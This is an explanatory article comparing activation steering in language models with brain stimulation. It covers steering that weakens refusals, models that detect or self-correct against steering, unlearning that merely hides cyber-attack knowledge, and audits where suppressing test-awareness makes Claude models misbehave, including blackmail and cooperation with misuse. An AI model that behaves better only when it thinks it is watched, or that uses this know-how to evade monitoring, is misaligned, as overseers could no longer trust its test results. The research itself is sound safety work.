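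Steering the main model, Qwen3.5-27B, raised the share of test prompts that received a coherent harmful answer from zero to 23% on one set and 35% on another. The fine-tuned model gave such answers to 20% and 29% of the prompts in those sets. In all six models, steering produced more harmful answers than the fine-tuning that the vector came from. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect, so the insecurity of the code mattered.

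The word "misalignment" may be too strong here. The original research on insecure code was striking because models gave disturbing answers to open-ended questions, even though they could still refuse direct requests for harm. Both of Cao and colleagues' test sets consist of harmful requests. Their result shows that steering from a narrow task can weaken refusals across many subjects, but it is weaker evidence that the steered model would volunteer harmful ideas in an ordinary conversation.

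The same study includes one of the clearest dose curves for steering. At a strength of 1, only 0.3% of the answers were both harmful and coherent. The figure rose to 37% at 2.5, fell to 13% at 3 and reached zero at 5. Cao and colleagues also rated coherence from 0 to 100. The average score fell from 94 to 4 as the strength rose from 1 to 5, and at 5 only four of 313 answers were coherent enough to count.

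Zero harmful answers therefore meant something different at the highest strength than in a normal model. A researcher who tested only strengths 1 and 5 would have concluded that the vector was nearly harmless.

### What a test of the intended behaviour would miss

A test of corrigibility or writing style normally contains no harmful requests, so it can't detect weaker refusals. To detect false refusals, researchers also need harmless requests, preferably some that sound dangerous. Similarly, a trial that measured only movement in Parkinson's patients would miss a change in mood.

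Adding a general test of ability doesn't solve the problem. At the strength Korznikov and colleagues used for Llama, random vectors hardly affected its MMLU score but still made it comply with some harmful requests. A model may also pick the right letter on a multiple-choice exam even when its longer answers have become confused.

A safety test has to be fairly large to detect side effects of this size. Suppose a vector gives the model an independent 4.6% chance of complying with each harmful request. A test with n requests then has a (1 − 0.046)ⁿ chance of finding no compliance, which is about 62% for ten requests and 9% for 50. The test should also include jailbreaks, since Li and colleagues found much larger effects with them than with plain requests.

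Researchers also need to test the exact steering strength and sign they plan to use. In Li and Kasneci's Qwen models, the original vectors mainly weakened refusals when added and usually strengthened them when subtracted. In Llama, both adding and subtracting the vectors often weakened refusals.

### Models that correct themselves

Resistance, like side effects, limits steering. Some patients with tremor lose part of the benefit of brain stimulation over months or years. Doctors disagree about how much of this loss happens because the brain adapts and how much because the disease gets worse. A language model can't build up tolerance in this way, because steering leaves its weights unchanged. It can still react to steering within a single answer, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next.

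McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate a probability while they amplified a feature for positions of the human body. The model began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. Its second attempt was much better, although it included an irrelevant law from optics.

Such recoveries were rare. The researchers used 38 requests for explanations and many unrelated features, and had another AI model judge the answers. Llama 3.3 70B openly restarted 7.4% of its 4,877 answers, and about half of the restarts led to a better answer, so it recovered 3.8% of the time overall. Four smaller Llama and Gemma models recovered less than 1% of the time. None of the models restarted an answer in 7,892 trials without steering, so steering triggered the behaviour. The count excludes answers that drifted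 back to the subject without an open correction.

McKenzie and colleagues then looked for features involved in these recoveries. They compared the model's activity on matched and mismatched questions and answers, and found 26 features that differed. Setting these to zero reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off other features with similar levels of activity did not reduce recoveries. The 26 features therefore contribute to self-correction, but about three-quarters of the restarts happened without them. About half of the features were more active when the answer matched the question, and the rest were more active when it did not.

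### Whether the model reacts to the steering or to the text

A steered model that corrects itself could be detecting the change in its activations or reacting to the off-topic text it has written. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic beginnings to the same model without steering. It corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about half of the steered model's. The text alone is enough to trigger a correction, and steering makes corrections rarer and less successful.

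It is harder to explain how the model stays on the subject after the correction, while the steering continues. The researchers compared three kinds of steered text in 447 cases, and a judge scored their relevance. Answers without a relevant beginning scored 8.7. Answers that continued a relevant beginning, itself written without steering, scored 30.4, and the model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. Relevant earlier text accounted for about half of the improvement. The rest may come from the wording of the correction, which could be an especially clear signal to change the subject, or from an internal process that counteracts the vector.

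Simple instructions can make self-correction much more common. With a prompt to stop and get back on track if it went off the subject, Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 31.7% of answers, up from 7.4%, and its recovery rate rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but each restart was no more likely to improve the answer, so the smaller model seems to have learned the wording of self-correction more easily than how to correct itself.

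Recovery could protect a model if an attacker interferes with its activations, but it could also undo steering that a developer applies for safety. McKenzie and colleagues tested only irrelevant topics, so their 3.8% does not estimate how often a model would resist other kinds of steering, such as steering towards honesty. A slightly more honest answer would give the model no comparable reason to start again, because it is not an obvious mistake like discussing body positions in a lesson on probability.

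### Training a model to detect steering

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude models could sometimes detect an artificial change to their activations, but not reliably. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, showed that training makes detection far more reliable. They fine-tuned seven models on 500 concepts, adding a concept's vector to the activations and training the model to report the change and name the concept. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the vectors, up from 7.9% before training, and named the right concept for 71.2%. None of the seven models reported steering when there was none, but two detected half of the vectors or fewer.

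A simple statistical model helps to explain when detection should work. If activations vary from prompt to prompt in a roughly normal distribution, the strength of the signal is

α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where α is the steering strength, v is the vector and Σ describes how activations normally vary. With only one number and a vector of length 1, this is the strength divided by the standard deviation. A push of 4 is easy to detect if the number normally varies by 1, but not if it normally varies by 10. The model predicts that detection should rise sharply once the push stands out from normal variation. In Gemma 2, detection was close to zero below a strength of 1 and above 90% at a strength of 2.

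The trained models learned to detect only some unusual activations. Gemma detected at least 64% of vectors from other methods when these pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, but fewer than 10% when they came from methods such as principal component analysis and pointed elsewhere. Someone who used such a method could therefore steer the model without triggering a report.

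Learning to detect steering also did not make the models resistant to it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa used vectors to push five models towards wrong answers on 150 factual questions, and all five were easier to mislead after the training. In Gemma, the share of answers that matched the intended wrong one rose from 14% to 40%. Part of the increase occurred because the original models often produced gibberish under very strong steering, which did not count as the wrong answer, while the trained models still wrote fluently and gave the wrong answer.

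A model's ability to report steering seems to be separate from its ability to cancel it. In Gemma, the changes caused by different concept vectors gradually turned towards a shared direction in later layers, and the model used that direction to report steering. This process does not remove the added vector, so the vector can still influence the rest of the answer.

The training itself had serious side effects. Gemma's MMLU score fell from 74% to 51%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 83% to 13%. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of harmful requests before the training and 23% afterwards, even without steering. Other kinds of fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so this increase may come from fine-tuning in general rather than from awareness of steering. The results still show that researchers who use steering in safety tests can't assume the model is unable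 to detect it.

### Whether larger models are harder to steer

If larger models recover better from weak steering but still become incoherent under strong steering, the usable range of steering strengths should shrink as models grow. The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports a small test of this idea with Google's Gemma 3 models. The author asked each model what type of bird a caracara is. The right answer is a falcon, but the author tried to make the model answer "owl" with a steering vector computed from the difference between "owl" and "hawk". The author raised the strength in steps and also gave each model five simple programming questions to see when steering began to damage its abilities.

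Smaller models gave the wrong answer at strengths that left much of their programming ability intact. The largest models became incoherent before they ever answered "owl". The three smaller models showed the same overall pattern on two further questions, about a capital city and a planet, and the range narrowed as model size increased.

The test is too small to establish a general trend. With only five programming questions, each mistake changes the score by 20 percentage points, so the upper end of the range is very rough. Each factual question had only one vector, and a better vector might have worked in the larger models.

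The choice of a false fact also matters. Larger models may store a well-known fact more redundantly, across more layers. That would make the fact harder to override, but it wouldn't make the models harder to steer in other ways. The author suspects that this explains much of the difficulty and is more worried by the difference between model sizes, but the same explanation could account for that difference too.

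Several commenters objected that the test used only the simplest form of steering, and one strongly recommended steering more layers. Another had tried a different method on Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters and had seen no clear limit as size increased. The author welcomed better methods but replied that safety would then depend on researchers continuing to invent new ones as models improve. That concern is reasonable, but it applies to most safety techniques.

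Other studies disagree on whether steering weakens as models get larger. McKenzie and colleagues cite research by Ali and colleagues in which contrastive activation addition became less effective in larger Llama 2 models. But Li and colleagues found that steering changed refusals more in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones, and in Cao and colleagues' tests it produced more harmful answers in the 9- and 27-billion-parameter Qwen models than in the 4-billion one. If a vector's intended effects weaken with model size while its side effects grow, the range of usable steering strengths will shrink from both ends. These studies used different models and behaviours, so they can't show whether both changes happen with the same vector.

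## Reading the internal state and adjusting the intervention to it

When the subcallosal depression trial failed, symptom scores could not show whether the current had changed brain activity as planned without relieving depression, or had never produced the planned change. In *Closing the Loop on Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression*, Widge, Malone and Dougherty (2018) attribute the mixed results of the early depression trials partly to doctors not adjusting the stimulation to produce a particular response in the brain. Dougherty had led one of the failed trials, so this explanation is partly a defence of the treatment, but researchers can test it if they can measure the response.

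A readout measures internal state independently of the behaviour being changed. It can show whether an intervention reached its target, and sometimes it reveals a problem before the problem shows in behaviour. Widge and colleagues mention depressed patients who relapsed after part of their implant failed, unaware that the device had stopped working. A sensor might have detected the fault before the depression came back.

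### Signals recorded in the brain

The best-established signal is the beta rhythm in Parkinson's disease, waves of brain activity at about 13 to 30 cycles a second. An electrode in the subthalamic nucleus can record as well as stimulate, and it usually picks up a strong beta rhythm in patients who have not taken their medication. The rhythm weakens when patients take their drugs or doctors turn on the stimulation, and stiffness and slowness tend to ease at the same time.

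In 2016 Wolf-Julian Neumann and colleagues compared recordings from 63 patients and found a correlation of 0.44 between the severity of symptoms and the strength of activity in a slightly wider band. That leaves about four-fifths of the variation between patients unexplained, so a single recording is weak evidence of how ill someone is. The rhythm is more useful for following changes in one patient, but even then it tracks tremor poorly and drops whenever the person moves.

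Depression has no signal as well tested as this. The closest is in *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation* (Alagapan and colleagues, 2023), an open-label study of ten patients with subcallosal electrodes that could record. Nine had responded after 24 weeks. Six patients had usable recordings, and the team trained a classifier on five of them to distinguish the first weeks of treatment, when the patients were ill, from the last, when they were well. The sixth patient improved and then relapsed. This patient's signal had moved back towards the pattern for illness about a month before the symptoms made the relapse clear.

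That early warning is the most interesting result, but it comes from one person. The other five improved as the weeks passed, so it is hard to tell whether their signal tracked recovery or just time since surgery. For example, tissue heals around a new electrode, which can change what it records. The relapse is evidence against time as the explanation, because the signal reversed as the weeks went on.

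The same measurement can also mean different things in different illnesses. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* (Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of 61 patients with Parkinson's disease and 46 with Alzheimer's disease. Electrode connection to the same memory circuit was associated with cognitive decline in the Parkinson's patients and cognitive improvement in the Alzheimer's patients. A scan showing that an electrode reaches this circuit is therefore not enough to predict whether stimulation will help.

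### Probes, and mistaking the intervention for its effect

A probe is the simplest readout for a language model. It multiplies each entry of an activation h by the matching entry in a learned list of weights w and adds the results. A high total means the concept the probe was trained to detect is probably present. This takes little enough compute to do for every token.

Measuring a steered model this way has a catch. If a researcher adds αv̂ to the activation, the probe's reading becomes

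w · (h + αv̂) = w · h + α(w · v̂)

If w · v̂ is 0.5 and the steering strength is 4, the probe's reading rises by 2 whatever the model does with the vector, because the probe is partly measuring the vector itself. Brain recordings have a similar problem. The stimulator's pulses are far larger than the signals from neurons, so engineers have to filter the pulses out. A rise in the probe's reading is better evidence of an effect on the model if the probe measures something that later layers had to compute from the steered activation.

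A probe can also detect a state well without showing how to change it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that appear only after a secret trigger. They steered the models along a probe direction built from questions Anthropic had used to detect such models, but this worked no better than steering along random directions.

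### Turning an activation into text and back

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, instead produce an open-ended description of a model's internal state. Each consists of two modified copies of that model.

The first copy, the activation verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the activation reconstructor, receives only this description and tries to produce the original activation. It is the same model cut off after the layer that the activation came from, with a final step that converts its result into the reconstruction. Training adjusts both copies to make the average error as small as possible:

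L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gave an error of 10 and the autoencoder's error were 3, the fraction would be 0.7.

An untrained copy of a model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word. The team therefore first trained both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which was prompted to imagine what a language model would be attending to at that point in the text. This brought the fraction of variation recovered to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning that rewarded descriptions for leading to good reconstructions then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions still miss at least a fifth of the variation.

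A description can score well without being true or even readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. Starting from readable summaries and penalizing large departures from them seems to have prevented this.

### What the descriptions got right

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tested the descriptions on questions with known answers, such as whether a description revealed user traits implied in the conversation. Descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they studied, although some gains were small. Opus 4.6's score on one classification test rose only from 83% to 86%.

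They also paraphrased the description, shuffled its points and translated it into French to test whether the two copies shared a hidden code. If the reconstructor relied on odd word choices or the order of the points, these changes should have ruined the reconstruction. Each did little damage, so most of the useful information appears to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

In the most direct test, the researchers edited a description of an activation to see whether the model's behaviour changed to match. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who grabs a carrot, and the description suggested that it was already planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit and carrots in the description with a mouse and cheese, reconstructed an activation from each version, and used the difference as a steering vector at a single token. When the steering was strong enough, the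 model stopped ending on "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were mangled.

Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the vector may have just promoted that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, without naming any number. Steering with the resulting vector produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. This is good evidence that the description had captured something the model was using, but the original preference for even numbers changed with small details of the prompt and did not seem to reappear through Anthropic's public interface.

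### Why the descriptions may still be unfaithful

The descriptions contain many false statements, and training did not make these rarer. The descriptions tend to get the theme right but the details wrong. For example, when given a text on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a famous chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average, so deletion is a weak test of any single claim.

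These error rates cover claims about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check against the text itself. Safety researchers care most about what the model suspects or intends, and claims about that can't be checked this way.

The verbalizer is also a complete language model, so it can add its own inferences to a description. If an activation encodes only that the text is a chemistry question with four options, the verbalizer could infer that this is an exam and write as if the model had recognised one. The reconstruction score would not necessarily penalise the guess. Descriptions may also omit some information because a model cannot put it into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the method mainly to generate hypotheses, including in safety audits, and then check them by other means.

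Natural language autoencoders also take a lot of computation. Training one with reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The method is much too slow for continuous monitoring of a model as it runs.

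### Example texts that anyone can check

A method from November 2026 avoids part of the problem by producing examples instead of descriptions. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to take a direction v and write a text x that activates it. They scored each text by running it through the original model:

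s(v, x) = max over tokens t of cos(v, hₜ(x))

Here hₜ(x) is the original model's activation at token t. The score is high if at least one token's activation points in nearly the same direction as v. Anyone with the model can repeat the calculation, but there is no comparable test for a claim that a direction means "suspicion".

The researchers gave the method steering vectors for known concepts, showed an AI judge eight of the resulting texts and asked it to pick the right concept out of ten. They also tested whether the method could name concepts that the model had to infer from a passage or a factual question. The table compares the method with a natural language autoencoder and with a search through 10 million tokens of ordinary text.

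| Task | Written examples | Language autoencoder | Text search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the concept behind a steering vector | 95.8% | 92.8% | 61.4% |
| Identify the trait behind a trained vector | 83.7% | 85.7% | 51.3% |
| Name a concept that a passage implies | 28.4% | 48.0% | 8.8% |
| Name the unstated link in a factual question | 50.0% | 81.5% | 31.5% |

The first two methods did about equally well on steering vectors. The autoencoder was clearly better at naming unstated concepts, perhaps partly because its descriptions were about four times as long and so had more chances to include the right word. For the first set of vectors, the judge identified the concept more often from the written examples than from the steered model's own output, where it succeeded 85.6% of the time. A researcher could use either method to check a vector for unintended concepts before steering with it.

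However, this check confirms only that a text activates the direction, not which property of the text does so or what else would. De Schamphelaere and colleagues found that their examples for a given sparse autoencoder feature were often too alike. Descriptions based on these examples matched only 38% of the other passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on ordinary text. About 11% of the features did not activate in any of eight attempts. These failures were common for features that depend on position, such as those for lists and tables, and very rare for features about topics.

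These gaps mattered in a test with implanted backdoors. When the trigger was a topic such as Norway, 69% of the generated texts named it, but none did when it was a three-digit code. A direction can evidently respond to a code even if the code can't be identified from the direction alone, at least by this method. All of these results come from one layer of one model.

### Hazardous knowledge that seemed to be gone

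Reading a model's internal state has already overturned a result based on its behaviour. Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, a process called unlearning, and then test the model with an exam. A standard exam for knowledge useful in computer attacks is WMDP-cyber, which has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. A model that scores about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four answers, appears to no longer have the knowledge.

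Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that had been through unlearning and concluded that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge. They took questions each model had answered correctly before unlearning and compared the probabilities it gave to the full text of each answer, instead of asking it for a letter from A to D. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer was still the most probable on most of these questions, according to a Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). Guessing would pick the right answer on about a quarter of them.

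That test still uses the model's output, though not the answer it would normally give. Examining the neurons gives more direct evidence. With some unlearning methods, text about computer security acted like a backdoor trigger and made the model's internal calculations go wrong. Other methods left the calculation mostly intact and suppressed the answer in the last layers. When the researchers returned a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state in several models, some of the suppressed answers ranked first again.

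Restoring old neurons might put some of the lost knowledge back, so this result doesn't quite prove that the knowledge was there all along. A further experiment gives stronger evidence. Two of the unlearning methods had shifted the activations in a consistent direction on security questions. Removing this direction raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. A single direction could hardly contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so the knowledge must have been elsewhere in the model.

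Nine of the 23 models did not pass the probability test. Knowing the answers to an exam also does not show that a model could carry out an attack. Hiding knowledge can be useful if the aim is only to stop ordinary users from reaching it, but it is a poor safeguard for a model whose weights anyone can download and change. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a separate study in which changed questions and strategic prompts also exposed information that had seemed to be gone in standard tests.

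### Stimulation that waits for a signal

In a closed loop, the readout determines when and how strongly to intervene. Responsive stimulation for epilepsy is the longest-established example in the brain. Surgeons place electrodes where the patient's seizures begin, and an implant in the skull delivers a short burst of current when it detects electrical patterns that tend to come before a seizure.

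*Responsive cortical stimulation for the treatment of medically intractable partial epilepsy* (Morrell, 2011) reports a blinded trial of 191 patients. Over 12 weeks, seizures fell by 38% with the bursts switched on and by 17% with them off. The benefit is real but no greater than that of thalamic stimulation, which runs on a fixed schedule. The trials involved different patients and calculated their averages differently, so we can't tell from them which approach is better, and they don't show that sensing adds much.

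The device may not work as its designers intended. In 2019 Kokkinos and colleagues studied recordings from 11 patients and found that better long-term results were associated with gradual changes in the patients' seizure patterns, not with bursts of stimulation that visibly interrupted a seizure. If that holds in larger groups, the repeated stimulation may matter more than its timing.

### Adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease

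For Parkinson's disease, an adaptive device can raise the current when the beta rhythm is strong and lower it when the rhythm is weak. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation in advanced Parkinson disease* (Little, Pogosyan and colleagues, 2013) tested this for short periods in eight patients. Blinded raters scored their movement 27% better than with continuous stimulation, although the current was on for less than half the time. Adaptive stimulation also did better than bursts at random times, which shows that the benefit came from following the signal and not just from stimulating less.

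Longer use has produced more modest results. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart and colleagues, 2025) followed 68 patients who were already doing well on continuous stimulation. The trial set a goal for hours of good movement based on how they had done with continuous stimulation. On one adaptive setting 91% met the goal, and on another 79% did. The trial did not randomly assign patients to adaptive or continuous stimulation. It supports adaptive stimulation as a reasonable alternative for such patients but does not show that it is superior. The FDA approved the device in February 2025.

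Adaptive stimulation is more promising for walking, which continuous stimulation often does little to help. Fleeting and colleagues describe a system that uses signals from the cortex and the globus pallidus to change the current as the patient swings a leg. In a double-blind comparison with continuous stimulation in five patients, it reduced falls without making other movement worse. Another team switched between settings according to whether the patient was sitting, standing or walking, and reported improvements in three people. These studies are very small, but they suggest that a sensor is most valuable when the best setting changes from minute to minute.

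### Sensing implants for depression

Mood changes more slowly than a stride, and researchers have not agreed on a brain signal that tracks it. In 2021 Katherine Scangos and colleagues looked for one in a patient with severe depression, recording and stimulating through temporary electrodes in several brain regions over ten days. Fast activity in her amygdala rose when her symptoms were worse, and stimulating the ventral capsule and ventral striatum relieved them.

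The team then implanted a permanent device that stimulated her brain for six seconds whenever it detected the amygdala signal, up to a total of about half an hour a day. She improved within days and later went into remission. The treatment differed from earlier depression implants in its personal search, but researchers can't tell from a single unblinded patient whether the sensor, the choice of site or the intense care caused her improvement.

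Five years later, the evidence for this approach still comes mostly from uncontrolled studies. The Zhejiang University team, which in November 2026 reported remission in five of six patients, also used temporary electrodes to choose sites. In one patient, the electrodes covered nine regions on each side of the brain, and the team implanted the permanent device about two months later. According to Inside BCI, all six patients responded within one to eight weeks.

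The team compared its results with an international average response rate of 54% for depression implants, but patients in other studies can't serve as a control group. It has not published a paper or disclosed which depression scale it used. The best evidence comes from one patient, whose symptoms changed markedly when the stimulation stopped and eased when it resumed. The team did not report any blinding, and even a blinded version of that test would show only that stimulation helped. To learn whether the sensing helped, researchers would have to compare the device with the same electrodes delivering the same amount of current on a fixed schedule.

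### Steering only when a condition is met

Researchers can build the same kind of arrangement in a model with a few lines of code. Bruce Lee and colleagues introduced conditional activation steering in 2024. They use one vector to recognise a kind of prompt and another to change the behaviour:

h′ = h + αv̂ if the reading is above a threshold θ, and h′ = h otherwise

A developer could use this to strengthen a model's refusal of hateful requests without affecting its responses to requests for recipes. The condition also limits side effects, such as refusals of harmless requests, to prompts that trigger the sensor.

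Another approach limits how far an activation may move. In January 2026, Christina Lu and colleagues described a direction that separates a chatbot's usual manner as an assistant from the other characters it can play. They measured each activation's position along the direction and intervened only if it fell below a minimum τ:

h′ = h + max(τ − h · v̂, 0) v̂

If the minimum is 5 and the position is 3, the intervention adds 2. If the position is 7, it adds nothing. The amount added depends on how far the model has drifted below the minimum, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one strength for every prompt. On prompts that used role-play to get around a model's refusals, enforcing the minimum reduced harmful answers by roughly half, with little effect on tests of ability.

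Timing can also be fixed in advance. *VERS* (2026) describes a way to make a steering direction by editing a natural language autoencoder's descriptions and reconstructing activations from the original and edited versions. The method adds this direction only at paragraph boundaries while the model reasons. It doesn't run the autoencoder during the answer, so the readout helps to design the intervention but doesn't control it, and no description has to be written at every step.

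### GPT-6 Astra's edit

The most widely discussed case of state-dependent steering is GPT-6 Astra's edit to a small Qwen model that often looped until it ran out of space. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) reports that Astra changed only 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on 500 competition problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains that the residual stream shifts in a consistent direction when the model loops. Astra edited two layers so that what they add points the opposite way. An MLP step multiplies its neurons' activity a by a table of weights W, and the state-dependent steering that Wang, Hsu and colleagues found in the edit has the form

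W′a = Wa + (s · a)u

The direction u is fixed, and s · a determines how strongly the model moves along it. The edit adds 2u when s · a is 2 and nothing when it is 0. Ordinary neurons work in a similar way, which is why Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a context-gated steering vector.

The edit removed an obstacle rather than teaching the model mathematics. Barry reports that the share of answers hitting the length limit fell from 93% to 33%, while instruction-following scores rose from 21% to 62%. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) adds that the unedited model already scores 44 to 52% with its long reasoning mode off, which is the default. On a Gemma model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the mathematics score only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

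It is less clear how much the sensing contributed. Barry found that a steering vector has the same effect. But Wang, Hsu and colleagues improved on Astra's result by training the sensing vector s while keeping the direction u fixed, so a better reading of the model's state did help. As with brain stimulation, the useful comparison is between the adaptive version and the best version without a sensor.

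### When the sensor is wrong

In a closed loop, an error in measurement causes an error in treatment. Walking or tremor can weaken a patient's beta rhythm, so a device that uses a weak rhythm as a sign of health may lower the current just when the patient needs it. In Astra's edit, s · a can be negative. If it is negative while the model is looping, the edit pushes the model further into the loop.

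False alarms become a serious problem when the condition is rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a sensor catches 95% of harmful requests but reacts to 1% of harmless ones. Among a million requests, it correctly flags 950 and wrongly flags 9,990, so more than nine in ten of the interventions are mistakes. How much these mistakes matter depends on what the intervention does. An epilepsy implant reacts to many patterns that would never have become seizures, which is acceptable because the bursts of stimulation are short and patients usually don't feel them. A chatbot that refused the harmless requests would be much more annoying.

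Missed cases are worse when someone is trying to cause them. The unlearned models that scrambled their calculations on security text in effect contained a sensor for the subject. The unlearning looked very successful on the ordinary exam because the exam's questions triggered the sensor. An attacker who finds a wording that doesn't trigger it, or who removes it from the weights, recovers the knowledge.

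A loop can also fail without its own measurements showing it. If an intervention holds an activation above a minimum, a probe that reads the same direction after the intervention will always give an acceptable reading, even if the model has begun to behave badly through some other mechanism. Likewise, a normal beta rhythm is weaker evidence of a patient's health when a device is adjusting the current to keep it normal. To find out whether the loop is still working, researchers need a second measurement that the controller does not use, and they must keep observing the patient's or model's behavior.

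## Steering in safety audits of AI models

Developers most need a measurement separate from the intervention when they use steering to judge whether a model is safe. Before releasing a model, they put it in invented situations where it could do something harmful, such as blackmailing an engineer, and count how often it does. A model that recognises the situation as a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic has therefore suppressed the internal signs of this recognition in several models and measured their behaviour again.

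### When a model recognises a test

The problem became hard to ignore with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Anthropic tested it on 100 invented scenarios that offered an opportunity for misconduct. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's published report on its tests of the model, states that Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, while its predecessor did about 11% of the time. But more than 80% of the new model's answers also mentioned that it might be in a test. The model could have become better behaved, better at recognizing tests, or both.

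Anthropic withheld the full results of three families of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company explained that the model clearly recognised the tests and that Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model talked so often about being tested.

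A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better. If it thinks nobody in the test is real, it has less reason to be careful. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?* cites a post by Rajamanoharan and Nanda called *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware*. Developers therefore can't assume that every test score overstates how well a model behaves outside tests.

### What Anthropic suppressed

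For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent the model's recognition that it was being tested. Ten were sparse autoencoder features. Four of these, including one for fake or suspicious content, had become more active on such tests during training. The researchers found the other six less systematically, for example by looking at which features were active when the model mentioned being tested. The remaining four vectors came from contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then steered against each vector at every token.

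All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it start misbehaving, at most 8 or 9% of the time. Most of the others caused misbehaviour 1 to 5% of the time or not at all. Ten random autoencoder features, scaled to the same length, reduced the mentions less and caused no misbehaviour.

The choice of direction therefore mattered. The comparison is weaker evidence against general disruption, because Luo and colleagues showed that two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. The 8 to 9% is also closer to a maximum than to a typical result, because the researchers had adjusted the strength by hand to get the largest effects they could without garbled text.

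The effect depended heavily on the test. Misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in a test about financial crime. Steering affected an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 more, and some vectors made it misbehave more often than its predecessor. Anthropic concluded that behaviour improved during training partly because the model recognised tests, but that it had also become better behaved in other ways.

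The company repeated the experiment on later models, with different vectors and controls.

| Model | Vectors suppressed | Control vectors | Change in misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ten features and four prompt contrasts | Ten random features | From 0 to at most 8–9% in one test, little or none in two others |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Several features and four prompt contrasts | Random features | Slight, with similar but weaker effects from the controls |
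| Claude Opus 4.6 | Four prompt contrasts | Contrasts between neutral sentences | Moderate with one vector, much smaller with the others |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Three prompt contrasts | Contrasts between neutral sentences | Moderate with all three, mainly more cooperation with misuse |

Before testing Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed parts of the training that it suspected of teaching the model to recognise tests. The model still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5. Heidari and colleagues found a possible reason why removing training data may not be enough. They studied the Olmo models, whose training stages are public, and could already distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones by the base model's activations, before any training as a chatbot.

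The Opus 4.5 results are the hardest to interpret. On tests of deception and sycophancy, some chosen vectors made behaviour worse, some improved it, and random features sometimes changed the scores just as much. Anthropic attributed part of the effect in its broader audits to steering itself, which pushes the model into an unusual state. Blackmail was an exception, because it rose slightly with some of the chosen vectors but not with the random features.

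For Opus 4.6, Anthropic made the control vectors from pairs of sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". This makes the comparison fairer, because the control and real vectors both come from subtracting one prompt's activations from another's. Suppressing the contrast between being tested and talking to a user made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse and with harmful instructions from developers. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero with every vector.

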